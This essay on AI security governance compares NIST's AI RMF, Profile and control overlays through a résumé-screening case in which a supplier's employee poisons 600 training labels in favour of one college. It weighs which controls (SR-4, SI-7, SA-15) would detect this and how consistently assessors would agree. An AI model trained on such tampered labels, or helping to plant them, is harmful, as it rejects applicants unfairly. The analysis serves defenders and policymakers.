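Résumé screening is one of the outline's two scenarios, yet only one of the eleven worked entries mentions poisoning by name. NIST's discussion of SI-4(2) describes automated monitoring that identifies attempts to subvert the model. The binding text requires automated tools to analyse events in near real time, and a company could satisfy it by monitoring its servers. That monitoring would not detect the poisoning in this case, because the supplier's employee changed the labels before the company received them.

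SR-4 fits the risk better. It requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and associated data that it lists. If the company lists its servers but not its training data, it can satisfy the control without keeping any record of the résumés. The outline so far gives only SR-4's number and name. NIST could prevent this omission by setting the parameter to "every dataset used to train or update the model, including its labels".

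With that parameter, an assessor could pick 50 résumés at random and ask who labelled each one, when they did it, and whether anyone had changed the label since. Two assessors would usually agree on whether the company could answer. They would also know whom to ask, because PL-2, which is in the low baseline, requires a system security plan that identifies the people responsible.

The assessors would first have to find out whether SR-4 applied. NIST states in the outline that organisations tailor the overlay's controls and apply them "on an as-needed basis". A company that decided it did not need SR-4 would have nothing to show the assessors, who could disagree about whether the decision was reasonable.

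Even a strict SR-4 might not expose the false labels. If the supplier's employee had permission to edit labels, the records would show 600 authorised changes and valid provenance. An integrity check under SI-7 would show that the file had not changed since delivery. To detect the problem, someone would have to notice that all 600 changes concerned one college.

### Whether two assessors would agree

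The table gives likely verdicts on four pieces of evidence the company might offer, assuming the company has listed all its training data under SR-4.

| Evidence | MEASURE 2.7 | ID.AM-07 | SR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memo stating that the security team reviewed the model | Assessors may disagree | Not enough | Not enough |
| A list of datasets with suppliers and delivery dates | Not enough | Assessors may disagree | Probably not enough |
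| A history of every label | Useful but not enough | Enough for this dataset | Enough, if the company keeps it current |
| Scores with and without each certificate | Strong evidence | Not relevant | Not relevant |

Assessors reach the most consistent verdicts under the overlay, but the test most likely to reveal the false labels counts only under the AI RMF. An overlay could include that test through SA-15(1), which requires developers to define quality metrics and provide evidence that they meet them. In its added discussion, NIST mentions metrics for the reliability of training data. One such metric could limit how much any single qualification may raise a score without a documented reason. This limit would be as easy to assess as SR-4 and more likely to detect the poisoning.

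NIST could measure agreement before it publishes the final overlay by giving pairs of assessors the same evidence. A simple percentage would be misleading, because assessors who approve almost everything will often agree by chance. If each assessor independently marks 90% of items as met, they will agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82% of items.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for this. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two assessors actually agree on 85% of items, kappa is

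(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

Agreement of 85% would be little better than chance here. NIST should rewrite any entry that scores that low, or accept that it is advice rather than a requirement.

### What an assessable control is good for

Controls are most useful when one organisation depends on another. The company cannot inspect its supplier's office every week, but it can write SR-4 into the contract and require the supplier to deliver each label's history with the data. If the history is missing, the supplier has broken the contract. A clause that only required the supplier to "follow the AI RMF" would be much harder to enforce, because the supplier could choose which suggestions to adopt.

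If 40 companies buy the same résumés, they could all use one assessment of the supplier's records, although each would still have to test its own model. FedRAMP already uses SP 800-53 controls, so agencies could add an AI overlay without making cloud providers learn new terminology.

These advantages depend on binding text, and the current outline adds very little of it, so the overlay differs less from the Profile than their formats suggest. An assessor who relied on the discussion of SI-4(2) would have to interpret advice, as an assessor does under ID.AM-07.

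An overlay is also incomplete by design. Digital Health Insights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) quotes NIST's concept paper, which says the overlays "will not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise". A contract that cited only the overlay would leave out the ordinary controls that the overlay assumes are already in place.

### What general guidance covers that an overlay does not

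Suppose nobody tampers with the labels, but the company's managers have favoured men for 20 years. The model learns from their decisions and ranks female applicants lower. The training data have valid provenance, the permissions are narrow and the integrity checks pass, so the company could satisfy the security controls and still discriminate against women.

The AI RMF covers bias under MEASURE 2.11. In its discussion of CM-4, NIST's outline warns that small configuration changes could introduce bias, but the bias in this example was there from the start. The Profile covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help either.

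The same is true of safety and misuse. A manager could use an accurate, well-protected screening model to find and reject applicants who are likely to join a union. An attack taxonomy would not lead to a control against this, because the manager is an authorised user. Under the Map function, however, the company should ask what the model is for and whom it could harm. If it answers honestly, it might restrict or abandon the model.

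General guidance also suits an organisation that has no security programme, whereas the overlays and the Profile are written for organisations that have one. A charity with 12 staff that rents a screening service probably has no system security plan, and it could not implement SR-4 inside the provider's systems. It can still decide who is responsible, ask the provider how it tests for bias, and have a person read every rejected application. But the framework has 72 outcomes, which is a lot for 12 people, so a one-page selection would probably help the charity more.

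Broad outcomes also go out of date more slowly. MEASURE 2.7 applies to the agents of 2026 even though NIST wrote it before they were common. The overlay outline relies on attack codes from the March 2025 taxonomy, and once the November 2026 draft is final, NIST will have to check whether the outline's mappings still hold.

General guidance has needed updates too. NIST added the generative AI profile only 18 months after it released the framework. The current revision shows that such guidance can also change for political reasons. The instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion does not require NIST to remove testing for bias, but employers that rely on MEASURE 2.11 should check the revised text.

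### Using both, and an example from banking

NIST says organisations can use the AI RMF and its security-focused Risk Management Framework together, because an AI system's security is closely tied to the infrastructure it runs on. The résumé company could use the AI RMF to decide whether to screen applicants by machine and which harms to test for. It could then use the overlay to protect the data and the model, and include the results in its evaluation under MEASURE 2.7. The certificate test would belong to both, because it can reveal poisoning as well as unfair preferences.

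The main danger of using both the framework and an overlay is that each team assumes the other has dealt with a problem. The security team may leave false labels to the data scientists as a data quality issue, while the data scientists leave them to the security team as an attack. One named person should therefore be responsible for the labels from purchase to retraining.

US bank supervision already combines general guidance with graded controls. Since the autumn of 2026, examiners at one federal regulator have had a framework for judging how banks use AI, mainly generative models and agents. Its sixteen components range from permitted uses to internal audit. Examiners consider how AI affects existing categories of risk, such as credit and operational risk, rather than treating it as a separate category.

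The framework's central principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need more oversight than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers resembles NIST's impact levels. Most of its other content is closer to the AI RMF, because examiners adapt it to each bank.

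This combination works partly because an examiner can ask follow-up questions. If a bank produced only the two-page memo, the examiner could ask what the security team had tested. A company that assesses itself has no one to ask such questions. Because the considerations are illustrative, two examiners could still reach different conclusions about the same bank.

The tiers would be worth using in an overlay. NIST could require the certificate test only for models that reject applicants without human review, and make it optional for models that group applications alphabetically or by subject. Small employers with low-risk uses would avoid unnecessary work, and assessors would still have a definite rule to check.

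### Evidence from practice

The clearest evidence about how people read these documents comes from NIST's consultation on the Profile, where participants in the January 2026 workshop asked for resources for both general risk management and implementation. This supports NIST's decision to work on both, although people who attend an AI security workshop are probably better informed than most employers.

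Commenters also had trouble with the Profile's general language. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April working session reports that they found the three priority levels unclear and asked how NIST had assigned them. Many found the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous. NIST meant it to show where AI makes no material difference. For example, encrypting a model's weights is much like encrypting any other stored data.

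NIST preferred to remove the priorities and replace the phrase with a statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme. It argued that priorities differ between sectors, could conflict with those in other profiles, and might soon become outdated. These are good reasons, but a company with a small budget would lose the advice on what to do first. Some commenters instead suggested agreeing on minimum standards for matters such as provenance checks and agents' privileges. An overlay would be a better place for these standards than the Profile.

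The commentary on these drafts contains more predictions about adoption than measurements. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could treat the Profile as a benchmark for diligence. If so, voluntary guidance could matter in court even though no assessor had checked it. Digital Health Insights expects the overlays to influence federal procurement and then spread to private companies, as earlier NIST controls did. Both forecasts are plausible, but neither is evidence that the documents make AI systems safer.

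Adoption figures alone could not settle that question either. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, for instance, certifies that organisations have a small set of basic technical controls. If certified businesses had fewer incidents than others, the controls might be the reason, but careful businesses may also be more likely to seek certification. A fair evaluation would have to compare similar businesses or, better, randomly choose which businesses get help with certification.

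NIST's consultation essays and overlay outline do not compare the results of general guidance with those of an overlay. A fairly cheap trial could do so. NIST could recruit 100 companies that train screening models and randomly assign half to use the AI RMF and half to use a finished overlay, with equal budgets. With the companies' consent, it could then give each a test dataset containing 600 false labels and count how many companies found them before training a model. NIST should also count the false alarms and the hours spent, because a company could avoid poisoned data by rejecting every dataset, but it would then be unable to train a model.
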